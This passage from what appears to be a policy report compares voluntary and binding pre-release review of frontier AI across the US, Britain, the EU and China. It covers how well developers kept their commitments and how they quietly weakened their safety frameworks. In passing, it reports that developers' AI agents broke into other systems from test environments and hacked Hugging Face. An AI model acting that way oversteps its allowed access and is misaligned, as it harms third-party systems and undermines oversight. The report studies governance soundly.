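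Several of the 2026 designs would need changes to provide those protections. The NSA's classified threshold would be a weak basis for mandatory approval, because a developer couldn't know the standard it had to meet. Hassabis's mandatory stage sets no deadline for a decision and provides no appeal. Anthropic's framework and ARI's both give a court a role. The least obvious problem is in the "FDA for AI" approach, which makes the developer prove that its product is safe, whereas *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the censor. Congress could require the developer to supply the evidence and still make the agency justify any refusal to a judge.

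A lighter regime wouldn't remove the constitutional risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that even disclosure rules may violate the First Amendment, with California an early test case. A statute that combined disclosure rules with a gate would have to survive one challenge for compelling companies to speak and another for possibly stopping them from speaking.

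## Whether voluntary stages become binding

Hassabis and OpenAI both propose a voluntary stage followed by a binding one. If the binding stage never arrived, the United States would still have roughly the voluntary review it has now. The better developers keep voluntary promises, the less that would matter. Other governments have also said they would make such promises compulsory, and what they did afterwards is some evidence of how likely this outcome is.

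### How well developers kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

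A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything, so the scores don't mean that companies broke nearly half their promises. Some had good reasons to keep their security arrangements quiet, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. But the scores do show that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept a promise. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor them. The big developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent.

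At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Google and others agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. In the best-known lapse from that promise, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document much like a system card. A six-page card followed three weeks later and a longer report in late June. Sixty British lawmakers signed a letter calling this "a troubling breach of trust", as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including Britain's AISI had checked the model, but it also said AISI had received the model only after release.

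Google had called the March version a "preview", and the lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model. OpenAI also relied on a definition when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Nobody showed that either company was hiding a danger. But developers could avoid a review window "before release" if each can decide what counts as a release.

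Outside testing can also come too late to cover internal use. OpenAI disclosed that external tests were completed only after a period of broad use inside the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index graded nine developers in July and gave none higher than a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share that concern. The grades therefore deserve some caution, but OpenAI's disclosure about when testing finished doesn't depend on the graders' views.

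### Promises that developers can rewrite

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young field, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Many of the frameworks contained promises that are hard to break, saying only that a company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development.

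In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. About three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Counting the 173 new commitments, slightly more than half of all changes added or strengthened something. Developers that published accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of the weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings. Claude models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages may be off.

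One of the unannounced changes directly affects pre-release review. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version of its framework left outside evaluation to the company's discretion. This change was not among the 12 items in the framework's list of changes.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. That condition has some merit, because a developer that stops alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. The same risk is also a reason for a binding rule, which would stop the competitors too.

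California has already made some voluntary commitments enforceable, because its SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. An early dispute shows that a framework's wording can leave it unclear what the developer must do. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company conceded that its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such independence.

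Fortune (2026) reported that by July some critics thought an internal OpenAI model had reached the higher "critical" level, at which the framework calls for safeguards before development continues. In both disputes, the company had written the rule and also judged whether its model had triggered it.

Making a framework binding could give its author a reason to write a vaguer one. Zhu found that 60 per cent of changes made before SB 53 took effect were unannounced, compared with 67 per cent of those made after. With only three revisions in the first group and five in the second, the difference could easily be due to chance.

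### Britain keeps postponing its law

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share test results. Labour's manifesto that year promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. After Labour won the election, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, repeated the aim. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026).

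In October the UK government announced an AI security package that included smaller changes to legislation (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). A month later, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to get access to a model or halt its deployment. AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release and can't make a company act when they disagree about whether the model is safe.

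On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He feared that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, and said no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials worried more specifically that AISI could lose its early access to American models because of a new regulator.

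The voluntary stage has therefore become an argument against the binding one, because the more useful AISI's access becomes, the more the government has to lose if developers respond to a law by withdrawing it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, but a company might stop selling in Britain rather than comply. Congress faces much less risk of this, because the leading developers are American and could hardly give up their home market.

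### The European Union set the date in advance

The EU passed its binding law before it had a voluntary code. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice then set out the details. Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, still have to obey the Act. The duties applied from August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

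The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer doesn't need approval before launch, but it has to do the required work and document it, and the Commission can step in if it finds a problem. The code also asks for outside evaluation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes two exceptions, one for a model similar to one already considered safe enough and one for a developer that can't find a suitable expert.

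On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after the companies' agents broke into other systems from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, so the first big case may depend on whether the law applies to a model before release.

The powers took effect on the date fixed in the law, but fixing a date did not guarantee the means to use them. The Next Web reported that enforcement depends on a team of 36 people and that Brussels has agreed to reduce the Act's requirements.

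### China requires a filing before launch

China made its review compulsory within months of the first wave of public chatbots. Under rules in force since 15 August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to everyone on 31 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, or about 20 a month.

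That is far more than the 36 reviews a year that an American body might face, but the two workloads aren't really comparable. Chinese assessments largely concern the content a service produces. Technical requirements published in 2024 call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers at least 90 per cent of the time, with political content a major concern. Examiners can check such answers much faster than they can find out whether a model can break into a power grid. The filing duty also doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally.

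The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that binding rules on content labels and incident reports made Chinese firms more accountable than Western ones on some measures. The institute's 2026 graders were less impressed by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which had published no safety frameworks. The graders thought that leaving everything to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks.

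### Voluntary consultation on engineered crops

In an older American example, the FDA in 1992 encouraged developers of genetically engineered crops to consult it before selling food made from them, and developers routinely did. In January 2001, two days before George W. Bush replaced Bill Clinton as president, the agency proposed making this compulsory, with notice at least 120 days before a food went on sale. It never made the proposal final, and consultation was still voluntary more than two decades later.

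The rule didn't go through, even though an engineered corn approved only for animal feed had caused a food scare by turning up in taco shells four months before the proposal. The change of government probably hurt its chances, and the success of the voluntary system may have too. If nearly every company already consults the agency, a legal duty changes little, and few people will fight for it. Hassabis's plan could run into the same problem, since a trial in which every developer cooperates might persuade Congress that the mandatory stage is unnecessary.

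There are reasons to expect a different outcome with AI. A new crop takes years to develop, so a company loses little by talking to the FDA for a few months. A frontier developer may lose customers to a rival within weeks, so full cooperation is less likely to last. The FDA could also leave consultation voluntary because it already had the power to act against unsafe food on the market. No American agency has a comparable general power over AI models. The failure of the 2001 rule, which would have required notice but not approval, shows that even a fairly mild second stage can stall.

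### What moved governments and companies

Industry consent seems to have mattered most in the American states. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals and found that modest bills resembling what companies already did became law, while the heaviest ones failed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. None of the newer state bills CSIS examined includes that requirement. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final version. Voluntary practices can therefore become law, but usually at about the level companies have already accepted.

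Incidents can raise the level of regulation a company will accept. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Fortune (2026). One expert thought the request might also hinder competitors.

Legislatures have reacted more slowly. The break-ins of 2026 gave the British committee much of its material but didn't lead to a bill, and talks in the US Senate stalled in the month public alarm peaked. The American executive, by contrast, froze Fable 5 three days after its release. A serious incident during a voluntary stage might therefore lead straight to improvised restrictions, without the standards, deadlines and appeals that a planned second stage could provide.

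Elections have not reliably led to a binding stage. One new president took office just as the FDA published its proposal, and another revoked Biden's AI orders. In Britain, the party that had promised the law won the election and then delayed it.

### Dates, capacity and proof

The current proposals differ in what would start the binding stage and in what applies until then.

| Trigger | Example | What could hold it up | Until then |
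| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A date | EU enforcement powers, August 2026; New York's RAISE Act, January 2027 | Legislators change the date or weaken the rules | Existing rules and voluntary practice |
| Capacity | OpenAI's blueprint, once CAISI has enough expertise and staff | Congress doesn't provide the money | Voluntary testing |
| Capacity | ARI's design, once good private verifiers exist | The verifiers never appear | Federal examiners enforce binding rules |
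| Proof | Hassabis's plan, once the tests are "effective and robust" | Too little evidence, or nobody named to judge it | Voluntary review |
| None | The June executive order | Nothing is scheduled | Voluntary review |

Suppose Congress passed a law in July 2027. If the law set a start date one year ahead, the duty would begin in July 2028. If it instead required examiners to first catch 29 dangerous models in a row, and six such models appeared each year, the duty could not begin before spring 2032. Under OpenAI's condition, it might begin in 2028 or never, depending mostly on how much money Congress gave CAISI and whether the centre could hire.

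A date has the opposite weakness, because it may arrive before the examiners are ready. Congress could allow for this by letting CAISI's director ask for a single delay of, for example, a year, with published reasons. Anyone who wanted a longer delay would have to persuade Congress to pass a new law. Under OpenAI's and Hassabis's plans, supporters of the binding stage have to do the persuading, while opponents can wait.

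ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also sets a capacity condition, but only for handing checks over to private verifiers. Its binding rules come first, so a company that would rather deal with private verifiers than federal examiners has a reason to help good verifiers get started. By contrast, a company that dislikes compulsory testing benefits under OpenAI's blueprint if CAISI stays short of staff.
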